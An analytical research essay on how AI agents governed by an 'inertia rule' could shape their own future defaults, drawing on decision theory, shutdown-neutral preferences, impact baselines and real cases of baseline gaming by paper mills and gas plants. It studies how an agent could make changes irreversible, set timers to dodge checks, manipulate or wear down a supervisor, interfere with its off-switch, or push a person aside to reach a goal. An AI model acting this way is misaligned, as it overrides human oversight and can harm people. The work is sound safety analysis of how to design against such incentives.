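A newer proposal tries to stop anyone from choosing a convenient default. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that charges an AI agent a toll for the risk of each action before the agent takes it. A contract pairs every risky action with a default, which is a milder action that serves the same purpose. For example, the default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for a real trade is a simulated one. The toll is the risk of the action minus the risk of its default. The company running the agent can't change the pairing after seeing the toll.

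The design also stops an agent from lowering its total toll by splitting one large action into several small ones. Chen defines a second version of the toll, based on the agent's total exposure, such as the amount of money it has put at risk. If Φ(E) is the toll for total exposure E, an action that raises exposure from E₁ to E₂ incurs a toll of Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁). Over several actions the intermediate terms cancel, so the total toll depends only on where exposure starts and ends. This holds only if the agent can't reset its record, for example by opening a new session or renaming an action.

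Even with the pairing fixed, the agent's earlier actions still affect the comparison, because the system calculates each toll from the current situation. Suppose an agent emails a customer the wrong invoice and could then send a correction. Sending the correction is less risky than saving it as a draft, so its toll would be negative, but Chen sets negative tolls to zero. So the agent gets nothing for correcting its mistake, just as the shopper gets nothing for closing the door.

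Self-restriction could also reappear, because the default has to be an action the agent can take at the time. If the agent had lost the ability to save drafts, sending the email might be the mildest option left that served the purpose. Sending it would then be the default, so its toll would be zero. To prevent this, the contract would have to keep using the draft as the default even after the agent could no longer save one.

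## Which definitions of the status quo leave the incentive in place?

Chen's contract specifies a default for every risky action, but the inertia rule doesn't specify one. In the two-period example, the default has so far been whatever the agent chose last. Designers could also define it as the result of doing nothing, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, a plan the agent made earlier, or whatever a person decides. The comparison below is new and assumes a sophisticated agent. The agent starts with X, which is worth 5. Y is worth 6 under every model until the signal arrives, and then between 2.8 and 9.2, depending on the model. Switching is free unless the text mentions a fee.

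### The last choice, or doing nothing

If the last choice carries on, the early switch is worth 1 under every model, as before. A chance of better evidence reduces this value but doesn't remove it. Suppose the agent has a chance r of learning how the coin landed after the signal but before its final choice. If it learns this, it will get 10 after heads and 5 after tails whatever its default is, an average of 7.5. The early switch therefore matters only if the agent learns nothing more, so it is worth 1 − r. After switching, the agent can still go back to X if it learns that the coin landed tails.

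Defining the default as doing nothing differs from defining it as the current option when that option needs upkeep. Suppose Y is a service that lapses in period 2 and is replaced by X unless the agent renews it. After the signal, the agent's models disagree about renewing, so it lets Y lapse and gets 5. Switching to Y early gains nothing by itself. But if the agent can set Y to renew automatically, doing nothing will keep Y in place, and the agent gets 6. It would therefore give up any amount below 1 to set up automatic renewal.

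People also shape their own future defaults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who always plans to save for retirement but spends the money when the time comes. The worker can sign up for a scheme that automatically deposits part of each month's pay and requires a month's notice to leave, and will then save without having to do anything more. This worker's problem is impatience rather than conflicting models, but the remedy is the same. Ortoleva lists pension plans, household electricity and car insurance among the markets where researchers have found status quo bias, and these are mostly arrangements that continue until the customer does something.

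The agent could also set a timer in period 1 that will replace X with Y in period 2 unless the agent cancels it, which makes Y the default. After the signal, its models differ on whether cancelling is better, so it lets the timer run. If using the timer subtracts 0.1 from the agent's payoff and an early switch subtracts 0.5, the agent uses the timer and gets 5.9. An observer who looked only for early switches would miss this, because the agent still holds X at the end of period 1.

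### The world as if the agent had never acted

A designer could rule out timers by defining the default as the world in which the agent never acted. That world has no timer, so X is still in place there. If the agent switches to Y in period 1 and its models then disagree, the inertia rule requires it to restore X. This is offsetting, as when an agent with the inaction baseline puts the vase back on the belt. The agent therefore gains nothing from an ordinary early switch and would lose any fee it paid.

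However, the agent can restore X only if X still exists. Suppose that in period 1 it can make Y irreversible, perhaps by dismantling the equipment that provides X. It will then still have Y after the signal. This outcome is worth 6 instead of 5 under every model, so the agent would give up any amount below 1 to make Y irreversible.

Making it harder to return to X can also work. Suppose restoring X would reduce the value of returning by c. After the signal, Y is worth 2.8 under the most pessimistic model, and a return to X is worth 5 − c. If c is above 2.2, keeping Y is better under every model, and the agent keeps it. If c is positive but below 2.2, the agent restores X and ends up worse off than if it had never switched or if there had been no obstacle to returning.

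The theories behind the inertia rule don't cover an agent that destroys its default. In the formal account of Echenique and colleagues, the agent can always choose the status quo, even when it isn't on the menu. Ortoleva also assumes that the status quo is available. If only Y is left, the agent takes Y, but if several options are left, it needs another rule to choose among them.

In one version of Ortoleva's theory, an agent with no status quo ranks its options with a single probability distribution. In another, it compares their worst cases over a smaller set of models than it would use if it had a status quo.

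Suppose X disappears but the agent can still choose an identical option, worth 5, that isn't its default. If its single distribution gives M a probability of 0.5, Y is worth 6 after either answer and the agent takes it. The agent also takes Y if it uses a smaller set of models, in which the probability of M ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, because Y is then worth at least 5.2. If the range is 0.2 to 0.8, Y could be worth as little as 3.6, and the agent takes the option worth 5. Losing a default can therefore make an agent more willing to choose an uncertain option, in line with Ortoleva's finding that a status quo makes agents more averse to uncertainty. An agent that foresaw this might want to get rid of its default even if a perfect substitute remained.

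Better evidence weakens this incentive more than it weakens the incentive to switch early. If the agent has a chance r of learning how the coin landed, leaving X in place is worth 5 + 2.5r. Making Y irreversible is worth 6 whatever the agent learns. The agent therefore makes Y irreversible only if r is below 0.4.

At r = 0.3, irreversible Y is worth 6 and leaving X in place is worth 5.75, so the agent chooses irreversible Y. If its last choice had stayed in force instead, the agent would have switched early and reversibly, with an expected payoff of 6.45. On these numbers, the definition that ignores the agent's past actions is more dangerous, because it leads the agent to replace a reversible early switch with one that nobody can reverse.

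### A plan as the default

A default can be something that isn't yet in place. In Ortoleva's theory, the status quo is an act, a function that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. "Take Y now" and "take Y later" give the same outcome in every state, apart from any fee, so if one can be the status quo, the mathematics allows the other to be as well.

Bewley's account of inertia may also leave the incentive in place, because the features shared by its three versions in *Knightian decision theory. I* don't determine whether a plan can be a status quo.

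Suppose that it can, and that switching early again lowers the value by 0.5. Before the signal, the agent compares whole plans. The table gives each plan's value under the two most extreme models.

| Plan | If M has a chance of 0.1 | If M has a chance of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep X | 5 | 5 |
| Pay 0.5 and take Y now | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Wait, then take Y | 6 | 6 |
| Wait, then take Y only after a match | 3.9 | 7.1 |
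| Wait, then take Y only after no match | 7.1 | 3.9 |

Only two plans beat keeping X under both models, and waiting is better than paying. The agent therefore adopts the plan to wait and then take Y, which becomes its default. After the signal, keeping X would improve on this plan under only one of the models, so the agent takes Y. It gets 6 in expectation and has no reason to pay 0.5 for an early switch. In a sense it still shapes its later default, but only by choosing a plan, and it changes nothing in the world until period 2.

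The drawback is that the agent leaves X for Y when X is worth 5 and Y is worth 2.8 under one of its models. Designers would adopt the inertia rule to prevent moves like this.

How much this matters depends on what the rule is for. A plan keeps the agent's decisions consistent, which was Bewley's aim according to *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory*. But if the rule is meant to stop the agent from acting on doubtful models, a plan creates a loophole, because the agent can approve an action early and carry it out when it would no longer approve it.

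In this example the agent has a good defence, because it knew that the signal was coming and took both answers into account when it made the plan. It would have no such defence if the evidence were something it had never considered, such as a warning that the coin might not be fair. A designer could therefore let a plan serve as the default only for evidence that the agent considered when it made the plan. The agent would then need a record of what it had considered, and it would have an incentive to claim that it had considered everything.

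### Is it rational to stick to the plan?

Philosophers call an agent resolute if it adopts a plan and then carries it out, even when it would choose differently if it started afresh. Edward McClennen developed the idea in a 1990 book. The best-known test of it is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You will have the money before it is time to drink, so by then you will have no reason to do it. Knowing this, you may be unable to form the intention.

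As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, McClennen and David Gauthier think a rational person who did well to adopt the plan would go on to drink the toxin. Many others find that conclusion unacceptable.

An inertial agent can avoid this dispute because it has no preference between X and Y after the signal, so taking Y doesn't go against its preferences the way drinking the toxin goes against yours.

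A closer comparison is John Broome's treatment of the story of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son Isaac. Broome assumes that neither obeying God nor saving Isaac is better, and that they aren't equally good. Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain and, once there, reasonably turn back. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because by then he has damaged his son's trust. So he can make two reasonable choices and still end up with a worse outcome than he could have had.

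Michael Bratman answers that a rational agent has some reason to keep to a plan unless there is a problem with it. Bratman's Abraham would either stay at home or carry out the sacrifice, and a similar inertial agent would take Y as planned. This requires much less than drinking the toxin, although a critic could reply that the plan has a problem if a model values Y at 2.8.

*McClennen on Resolute Choice* describes a more demanding standard, under which the agent must be able to defend its plan both when making it and when acting on it. The defence is that planning saves resources the agent values at both times.

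The inertial agent can meet this standard if it could have switched early. Without the ability to keep a plan, it would have paid the 0.5 fee and still ended up with Y. After the signal, Y without the fee is still better than Y with the fee under every model. If an early switch was impossible, the agent would have ended up with X, and after the signal Y is better than X under some of its models but not others. In that case, it could fully defend the plan in period 1, but in period 2 it could say only that nothing else is clearly better.

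An agent with a long future may not need detailed contingent plans to follow a maximal program, one to which it prefers no other. Bewley shows this in his 1987 paper on decisions over time, which also develops maxmin programming. This is a counterpart to dynamic programming, a standard method that solves a long series of decisions by breaking it into smaller ones. In some circumstances, a finite calculation in each period is enough, even if it ignores the distant future. An agent that worked this way would behave much like a satisficer, who looks for an option that is good enough.

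Maximality is a weak standard, though. In the table of plans, it excludes only two, keeping X and paying to take Y now. It allows the agent to take Y after only one of the answers. An inertial agent that starts with X can't adopt either of those plans, because one model values each at 3.9, less than the 5 the agent already has. So although Bewley's result makes planning look more practical, it doesn't guarantee that a simple calculation would lead to the plan the inertia rule selects.

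### Does planning complete the agent's preferences?

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a rule for agents that plan ahead but have no default. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and rules out any that was worse than another of these plans at an earlier point. It may then follow any remaining plan. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule avoids plans that are worse than another available plan. This result holds under certainty and, with further assumptions, under uncertainty.

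These proofs use a single probability distribution, and the gaps in the agent's ranking come from its values. They therefore don't directly cover dilation.

Petersen's work supports a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for AI agents that neither resist nor seek shutdown. Such an agent would have no preference about when it is switched off. It is important that these gaps in its preferences last.

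The researcher John Wentworth objected that incomplete preferences might not keep an agent from interfering with its off-switch. If an agent picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Knowing that the agent once found other plans acceptable does little to reassure someone who wants it to leave its off-switch alone.

Petersen replied that an arbitrary choice doesn't reveal a preference, since an agent that chose B over A today might choose A over B tomorrow. He also proved a limit on how far planning can fill the gaps in an agent's preferences when unforeseen options appear. If the agent can compare options only within separate groups, it can always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups.

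Another participant in the discussion described an agent that holds A, can trade A for B, and can then trade B for A+. The agent prefers A+ to A but can't compare B with either. To get A+, it has to trade A for B first.

An inertial agent faces the same problem if it holds a sure 5, can trade it for a bet worth between 2.8 and 9.2, and can then trade the bet for a sure 6. If its default is to continue with its last choice, it refuses the first trade because it knows it would then refuse the second. If its default is a plan, it makes both trades and gains 1 under every model, even though its models disagree about each individual trade. The critic's concern was that an agent willing to make such trades would sometimes act to influence whether someone switches it off.

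For an inertial agent, the objection is right about choices that the plan covers. In the two-period example, an inertial agent that has planned to take Y acts just like an agent whose only model gives M a chance of 0.5. But the two agents differ if someone unexpectedly offers a sure 7 for Y after the signal. The agent with one model accepts because it values Y at 6. The inertial agent refuses because Y is worth 9.2 under one of its models. An inertial agent still falls back on its default when its models disagree about a choice it didn't foresee.

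### A default that a person sets

Suppose a supervisor decides, after the signal, which option the agent will keep if its models disagree. If the supervisor will choose Y with probability q, regardless of what happened to the coin and M, the agent expects 5 + q. Making sure the supervisor chooses Y is therefore worth 1 − q to the agent, which is close to 1 if the supervisor would almost certainly have chosen X.

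The agent might do this by honestly explaining in period 1 that Y is better under every model. It might also mislead the supervisor or wear them down. Its payoff depends on which default the supervisor chooses and not on why, so the inertia rule gives it no reason to prefer honest advice when manipulation is easier or more reliable.

The agent has less reason to influence a supervisor who is likely to be well informed. Suppose the supervisor has a chance k of seeing how the coin landed and choosing the better option, and otherwise chooses X. Leaving them alone is then worth 5 + 2.5k, while getting them to promise Y in advance is worth 6. Under every model, the agent therefore seeks this promise only if k is below 0.4. The threshold is the same for making Y irreversible, because both acts prevent anyone from using later information.

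However, the agent would do even better if the supervisor promised to choose Y only when they hadn't seen the coin. That promise is worth 6 + 1.5k to the agent. Unless the supervisor is certain to see the coin, this is more than the agent would get by leaving them alone. So even an agent with a very knowledgeable supervisor would have some reason to influence what the supervisor does when they haven't seen the coin.

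### A default that no act can alter

Designers could remove the incentive by having someone restore X before every period, whether or not the agent has switched early, automated Y, destroyed X or tried to persuade anyone. The plan to take Y later would also have no effect, so the agent would have no reason to act in advance to secure Y.

This leads to an expected loss of 1, because the agent ends up with X instead of Y. The agent would also still sacrifice up to 1 to block the signal. Fixing Y as the default would avoid both problems, which fits the result for committees that some fixed default does at least as well as an inherited one. But the designer would have to know in advance that Y was better.

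The pattern resembles the tradeoff that Krakovna found in impact measures. A default that continues the last choice is like the stepwise baseline, since both accept the results of the agent's earlier actions. A default that leaves out everything the agent has done is like the inaction baseline and leads to offsetting. Restoring X every period is like using the starting state as the baseline. If another person replaced X with Y between periods, restoring X would interfere by undoing that person's work.

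A penalty for switching differs from the inertia rule because an agent can accept the penalty and switch, whereas the rule blocks the change. Suppose Y pays 20 on heads instead of 10. An agent whose only model gives heads a chance of 0.5 values Y at 11, so it will leave X for Y unless the penalty is at least 6. With a larger prize, it would accept a larger penalty.

After the signal, the new Y is worth 18.2 under an inertial agent's most optimistic model but only 3.8 under its most pessimistic one, so the agent keeps X. A large gain under one model can't make up for a loss under another. The prize would have to exceed 32 for Y to be better than X under every model, and if heads were impossible under one model, no prize would be large enough. An inertial agent therefore has to act before its models disagree, while an agent with a penalty can wait and incur the penalty later.

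The two kinds of agent also have opposite attitudes to irreversible acts. With the inaction baseline, an agent that can't undo a change may be penalized for it until the episode ends. In the vase example, the agent did better by putting the vase back, so it would prefer to keep that option. An inertial agent measured against the same kind of baseline would rather lose the option, because it knows it would use it.

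The table shows the maximum value of each way of securing Y in the two-period example, before any fee, if the agent would otherwise end up with X.

| Default in period 2 | What the agent has reason to do | Worth up to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's last choice | Switch to Y early | 1 | It may pay for a switch that would be free later |
| The result of doing nothing | Make Y run by itself, or set a timer | 1 | Y can arrive while the models disagree |
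| The world as if the agent had never acted | Make Y irreversible | 1 | The agent undoes its work or destroys its way back |
| A standing plan | Plan to take Y later, free of charge | 0 for an early switch | The agent acts while its models disagree |
| A person's decision | Influence that person | 1 | Manipulation pays as well as honest advice |
| X, restored every period | Nothing to secure Y in advance | 0 | The agent loses 1 and would still pay to block the signal |

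## Has anyone observed agents shaping their own baselines?

People and firms have shaped their own baselines. In laboratory experiments, committee members demanded more for a vote that would leave them with a worse default. Two paper mills in Maine turned down their own generators for five days to raise the baseline for their later payments, and gas plants in Russia increased their waste once they could earn credits for destroying the extra. None of these cases involves an AI agent. In the grid-world experiments, AI agents undid their own work to return to a baseline, but they did not move the baseline itself.

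### Committees in the laboratory

Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, put 96 students into committees of three. In each round, a committee divided 60 tokens, worth $2 in total. Every member proposed a division, and a computer picked one proposal at random. The proposal took effect if the one member with a veto and at least one other member voted for it. Otherwise the previous round's division applied again. Unlike the players in Dziuda and Loeper's theory, these members shared a fixed sum, so one member could gain only if another lost.

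After each round, the experimenter rolled a die to decide whether the game would continue. The chance of continuing was 3/4 in half of the sessions and 1/2 in the rest. This chance works like the discount factor δ, so Nunnari calls the committees with the higher chance more patient.

Suppose the veto member and the second member have 30 tokens each and the third has none. The veto member proposes to take the second member's tokens and offers the third a few of them in return for a vote. If the third member thought only about the current round, they would accept a single token. But the old default is worth something to them, because in a later round they might make the proposal and take the second member's 30 tokens themselves. Once the veto member holds those tokens, nobody can take them back. In Nunnari's solution, the third member therefore refuses any offer below

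30 × δ/(3 − 2δ),

which is 7.5 tokens if δ is 1/2 and 15 if δ is 3/4.

The students' behaviour fits this prediction fairly well. When a veto member's proposal passed, whichever of the other two members received more tokens gained an average of 9.0 over the default in patient committees and 5.8 in the others. The veto members themselves gained 7.7 and 12.8, respectively. Generosity alone doesn't explain why veto members gave more for a vote when the game was more likely to continue. However, members stayed together for a whole game, so some of them may have been trying to earn goodwill for later rounds.

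The theory also predicts that veto members will sometimes give up tokens to get a better default. Suppose the veto member has 20 tokens and the others have 30 and 10. In a patient committee, the veto member should accept a cut to 15 if one of the others loses everything, because that member's vote would then cost 22.5 tokens in the next round, compared with 30 for the cheapest vote under the old division. The results show little sign of such sacrifices. When another member's proposal passed, the veto member gained an average of 3.9 tokens in patient committees and 6.8 in the others, though these averages may hide some cuts.

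The theory did worst on divisions that gave substantial shares to both members without a veto. It predicts that the committee will abandon these divisions immediately.

| Current division | Predicted to last another round | Lasted, patient committees | Lasted, less patient committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto member has at least 40 tokens | Almost always | 98% | 97% |
| Every member has at least 15 | Never | 80% | 55% |
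| The two members without a veto share most of the tokens | Never | 67% | 29% |

Some students may have liked equal shares or disliked change, but those motives don't explain why such divisions lasted longer in patient committees. Another possibility is that the members without a veto protected each other, because one who helped the veto member take everything from the other would be more exposed in the next round. *Endogenous Limits on Veto Power in Dynamic Bargaining* (Sethi and Verriest, 2025) develops a theory in which these members can cooperate, and reports that it fits the existing experiments better than earlier models. On this reading, the students cared more about their later defaults than Nunnari's solution implies.

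These committees are mostly relevant to cases where an agent refuses an immediate gain because it would leave a worse default, like the agent that stayed on river water. They are less relevant to whether anyone would give something up in advance to get a better default.

### Two paper mills

In 2005, the operator of New England's power grid began to pay large customers for drawing less electricity at peak times. It calculated what each customer had saved by comparing the customer's meter with a baseline:

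payment = price × (baseline − electricity drawn from the grid).

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, later investigated several participants. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) explains how the operator set the baseline. The operator started with the customer's average use over the first five business days after enrolment. It then updated the baseline each day with the latest meter readings, but left out any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to use less.

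This exception protected honest customers, whose baselines would otherwise have fallen whenever they saved electricity. It also let a customer keep its first baseline indefinitely by making an acceptable offer every day.

Lincoln Paper and Tissue enrolled in July 2007. Its mill used about 20 megawatts (MW), some of it from its own generator. On each of the five baseline days, Lincoln turned this generator down by 3 MW shortly before measurement began at 7 a.m. and turned it back up just after measurement ended at 6 p.m. During those hours, the mill drew about 19 MW from the grid instead of its usual 16.

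Lincoln then ran the mill as it always had. On almost every working day for the next six months, it offered to cut its electricity use at the lowest price allowed, $50 per megawatt-hour, and the grid operator almost always accepted. Lincoln had asked the company that enrolled it, which confirmed that accepted offers would freeze Lincoln's baseline. The operator was therefore paying for a cut of about 3 MW that never happened.

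A larger mill, Rumford Paper, followed the same plan on the advice of an energy consultant. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) records that Rumford expected to recover its costs within a week.

| | Lincoln | Rumford |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity the mill used | 20 MW | 95 MW |
| Cut in its own generation on baseline days | 3 MW | 30–40 MW |
| Cost of replacement electricity | $10,000 | $120,000 |
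| Payments the mill received | $379,016 | $2,836,419 |

Lincoln received about 38 times what it had spent on its baseline, and Rumford about 24 times. Both mills accepted an initial loss that made sense only because it would change a later comparison, much as the sophisticated agent in the two-period example gave up 0.5 to switch early. FERC used similar reasoning to infer Lincoln's purpose. Running the generator was cheaper than buying from the grid, and Lincoln reduced the generator's output only in the hours that counted towards the baseline.

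Lincoln denied committing fraud. It argued that nobody had told it how to set a baseline, that no rule prohibited what it did, and that the generator was too unreliable to count as part of normal operations. It also claimed that the generator had been reducing its demand on the grid all along, so the right comparison was a mill without a generator. FERC replied that the procedure only required a customer to operate as usual. That seems the better reading of a programme meant to pay for changes in behaviour, but Lincoln's last argument shows that a baseline depends on which alternative the designer chooses for comparison.

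No court decided whether either mill had committed fraud. Both went bankrupt and settled, admitting the facts but neither admitting nor denying fraud. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) sets out Lincoln's settlement. Rumford's consultant, Competitive Energy Services, said in a statement that FERC's case would not survive a fair hearing in court, Turkel reported in a Maine newspaper.

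### Would a different baseline have stopped them?

No one could have detected the trick from the meter readings from the first baseline day onwards, because a mill that normally drew 19 MW and then made a real cut to 16 would have produced the same readings as Lincoln. Lincoln differed in what it did before the measurement started, which the baseline didn't include.

The grid operator could have updated the baseline every day, whether or not it had accepted an offer. Suppose each new baseline gave a weight of w to the old baseline and 1 − w to the latest reading. If the mill kept drawing 16 MW, the gap between its baseline and its use would shrink by a factor of w each day. At a constant price, its total payments would approach

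first day's payment / (1 − w).

Lincoln's share of the first day's payment was about $4,260. If w were 0.9, the trick would therefore have brought in about $42,600 instead of $379,016, still more than four times what it cost. It would have been unprofitable only if w were below about 0.57, so that an old baseline lost almost half its weight every day.

Such a rule would hurt an honest mill just as much, because its payments for a real and lasting cut would shrink at the same rate. The operator instead made it harder to keep a baseline frozen. In February 2008, it proposed raising the minimum offer price so that it would accept fewer offers and baselines would update more often. FERC notes that the minimum rose from $50 to $121 within days and that Lincoln never had another offer accepted. Lincoln's records suggest that more frequent updates would have lowered its baseline. The baseline fell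 from 19.39 to 17.73 MW over the six months, even though Lincoln failed to get an offer accepted on only seven days, five of them because it missed the deadline.

### Gas plants that earned credits for their own waste

The mills had to act before the grid operator started paying them, whereas the gas plants could raise their baseline and profit from it at the same time.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate agreement, a project in one country could earn credits for reducing emissions and sell them to another country. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide or an equivalent amount of another gas. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) examines two Russian sites that earned credits for burning waste gases. The gases were HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, and sulphur hexafluoride, which the sites produced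 for electrical equipment and partly lost as waste.

The baseline for such a project is what the plant would have released without burning its waste. If the baseline is calculated from the waste the plant produces now, producing more waste raises the baseline and earns more credits. A tonne of sulphur hexafluoride counted as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so at €10 per credit, destroying a tonne brought in €239,000, far more than it cost to burn.

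Two of the three projects at these sites first used a method with safeguards against this incentive. In June 2011, they dropped the safeguards and applied the change retroactively from January 2010. Waste production had jumped in the second quarter of 2011, to levels the plants had never reached. It rose for both gases at both sites, mostly because the plants produced more waste per tonne of product. The third project, which never had safeguards, showed a similar rise when it began.

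Kollmuss and colleagues report an estimate that 28 to 33 million of the resulting credits were excess, or 66–79% of the credits for the periods without safeguards. The timing is the best evidence that the credits caused the increase, because it is hard to think of another reason for waste to rise so sharply just when it became profitable. The plants resemble the agent that kept putting the vase back on the belt to earn its reward again.

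The projects also changed their account of the past. Their original documents stated that the plants had already been burning some of their HFC-23 before the projects started, which lowered the baseline. In 2011, the projects declared this inaccurate and adopted new documents stating that the plants had burned none. They also removed a deduction for legal limits on emissions. A different auditor confirmed each version.

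Some of the reported extra waste may never have existed. The plants' data contain impossible figures, such as periods in which they burned more HFC-23 than they produced. The projects also claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride emissions a year, although Russia's national inventory put total emissions at no more than 53 tonnes in any year from 2000 to 2007. Inventing waste would harm the climate less than producing it, but would raise the baseline just as much.

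Plants in developing countries earned credits under a separate scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. A later study by the research institute RFF was less critical of the scheme as a whole. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, the RFF study found that some plants had raised their own baselines by increasing production in the years used to set them, and so received too many credits. Other plants received too few, so the errors may have cancelled out across the scheme.

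### Would an inertial agent have done the same?

The operators of the mills and gas plants wanted money, and the students wanted tokens. As far as anyone knows, none of them followed the inertia rule, so their behaviour shows that people will move a baseline when they gain from it, but not that an inertial AI agent would.

Lincoln's figures give some idea of how the rule would change the decision. Suppose an inertial agent cares only about the mill's income, and its default is to run the generator as usual. Its models agree on the costs and payments but disagree about p, the chance of getting caught. If that happens, the mill has to return the $379,016 and pay a penalty of $5 million, which is what FERC imposed. Under a model with chance p, inflating the baseline is worth

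379,016 × (1 − p) − 10,000 − 5,000,000 × p.

This is positive only if p is below about 7%. An agent with a single model in which p is 5% would go ahead. An inertial agent would refuse if p were 10% in even one of its models, so the rule makes it more cautious about inflating the baseline.

The same rule could make the agent slow to stop. Lincoln had to submit a new offer each day, and its baseline could adjust when it missed the deadline. Suppose an inertial agent took over a mill where someone had already inflated the baseline and set the offers to go out automatically. Continuing the offers would then be the default. Even if cancelling them was better under most of the agent's models, the agent would let them run as long as the chance of getting caught was low enough under one model.

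## Can the agent's objective be changed so that it ignores its future defaults?

Designers could also change how the agent evaluates its acts, rather than the default itself, so that it sees no gain in having a better default later. The agent could look only one step ahead, ignore any benefit that comes through the default, receive compensation for holding the worse default, or act only when its present and future evaluations agree. Each change can stop the agent from giving up 0.5 to switch early in the two-period example. But the agent then usually ends up with X, worth 5, and it may still have a reason to block the signal.

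### Looking only one step ahead

*Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, simulates a central bank that follows Bewley's rule. The bank wants to keep inflation near 2.5% and output near its normal level. It doesn't know the neutral interest rate, which neither stimulates nor slows the economy, but believes it is between 3% and 4% after inflation. It is also unsure how large the shocks to inflation will be on average.

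Every quarter, the simulation calculates the best interest rate under each of the two extreme models. If the current rate lies between the two, the bank keeps it. Otherwise, the bank moves to the midpoint of the range or to the nearest edge, depending on the rule. With shocks estimated from Australian data from 1993 onwards, both rules produced long spells without change. The midpoint rule also produced some moves that the bank immediately reversed.

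For example, suppose the current rate is 3% and the range is 4% to 6%. The midpoint rule moves the bank to 5%, and the nearest-edge rule moves it to 4%. If the range then falls to between 3% and 4.5%, a bank at 5% has to cut its rate to 3.75%, while a bank at 4% can stay where it is.

The midpoint rule can also violate the inertia rule. The simulation uses a linear model of the economy with squared losses, so under each model, the further an interest rate is from the best one, the worse it is. If the current rate were 3.9%, moving to the midpoint of 5% would be worse than staying put under the model whose best rate is 4%. Moving to the nearest edge of the range would be better than staying put under every model.

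The simulation finds the best rate under a given model by assuming that the bank will follow that model from then on, although the bank will actually apply the inertia rule again next quarter. The paper acknowledges that this shortcut ignores how today's decision affects the actions available later. It also sketches a fuller method for two periods, which starts with a guess for the second rate, calculates the first, recalculates the second and repeats until the guess and the result match. The paper leaves open whether such a solution always exists and whether it is unique.

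An agent that used the same shortcut in the two-period example would get stuck at 5. Under each model, it would assume that it will take that model's better option after the signal. Switching is free by then, so it would value holding X and holding Y equally (both at 7.1 when M is 0.9, for example). It would therefore see no gain in switching early and would keep X, and after the signal its models would disagree.

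An agent that counts only its reward in the current period also stays at 5, because neither option gives any reward in period 1. The myopic agent described earlier did switch, because it treated each choice as its last and counted the final reward. A short horizon therefore removes the incentive only if the benefit of the better default arrives after the horizon ends.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) find that a longer planning horizon can either strengthen or weaken an AI system's incentive to influence what its users want. In one of their examples, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but once it has changed him, he rates each further one at 100. Leaving him alone earns 10 per step. Over two steps, influencing Bob earns a total of 0 and leaving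 him alone earns 20, so a system with a two-step horizon would leave him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so a system with a three-step horizon would influence him.

Clickbait is the opposite case, because it attracts clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later. A system that looks only one step ahead therefore chooses clickbait that a system looking further ahead would avoid.

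It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. Some recommender systems choose each video separately but score it by how long they expect the user to keep watching. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the developers keep retraining such a system on its own results, it will behave more and more like one that plans for the whole session. The same could happen with defaults. Suppose designers scored the early choice in the two-period example by the average final payment in past runs. Waiting would score 5, and switching would score 5.5 after the fee. An agent that picked the higher score would pay the fee to shape its default without predicting its own later choice.

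### Leaving out the path through the default

A more targeted approach is to let the agent plan ahead but remove the benefit it gets from its effect on the default. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a way to find such benefits using causal influence diagrams. These are networks of arrows that connect an agent's decision, the things it affects and the agent's utility. For the early switch, the main path is

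early act → default → final option → payment.

Another arrow runs directly from the early act to the payment because of the fee, and one runs from the signal to the final option.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it would matter to the agent whether it could choose its effect on that variable separately from all its other effects. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when some path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. The path above runs through the default, so an incentive to control the default is possible.

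Their test covers a single decision, so the diagram has to represent the later choice as a fixed rule. If this is the inertia rule, the final option depends on the default. The naive agent expects to choose freely later, so the diagram of its expectations has no arrow from the default to the final option, and the agent has no incentive to control the default. If someone restores X before every period, the arrow from the early act to the default disappears instead.

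The test is more useful for ruling out an intention to change the default than for establishing an incentive to do so. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Without that path, the agent may still change its default, but only as a side effect. If the path exists, the test can't show how strong the incentive is, or whether particular numbers produce one. For example, if M is between 0.4 and 0.6 in every model, the agent will take Y after the signal anyway, but the diagram looks the same.

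Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show how to train an agent as if one of the paths were missing. They designed the method for parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as people's political beliefs. The agent chooses the act a that maximizes

U(a, D(∅)),

where D(∅) is the state that the protected part of the world would have been in if the agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. The agent still gets credit for all its other effects.

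In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 and the long path is worth 1, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective, the agent evaluates the short path as though the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

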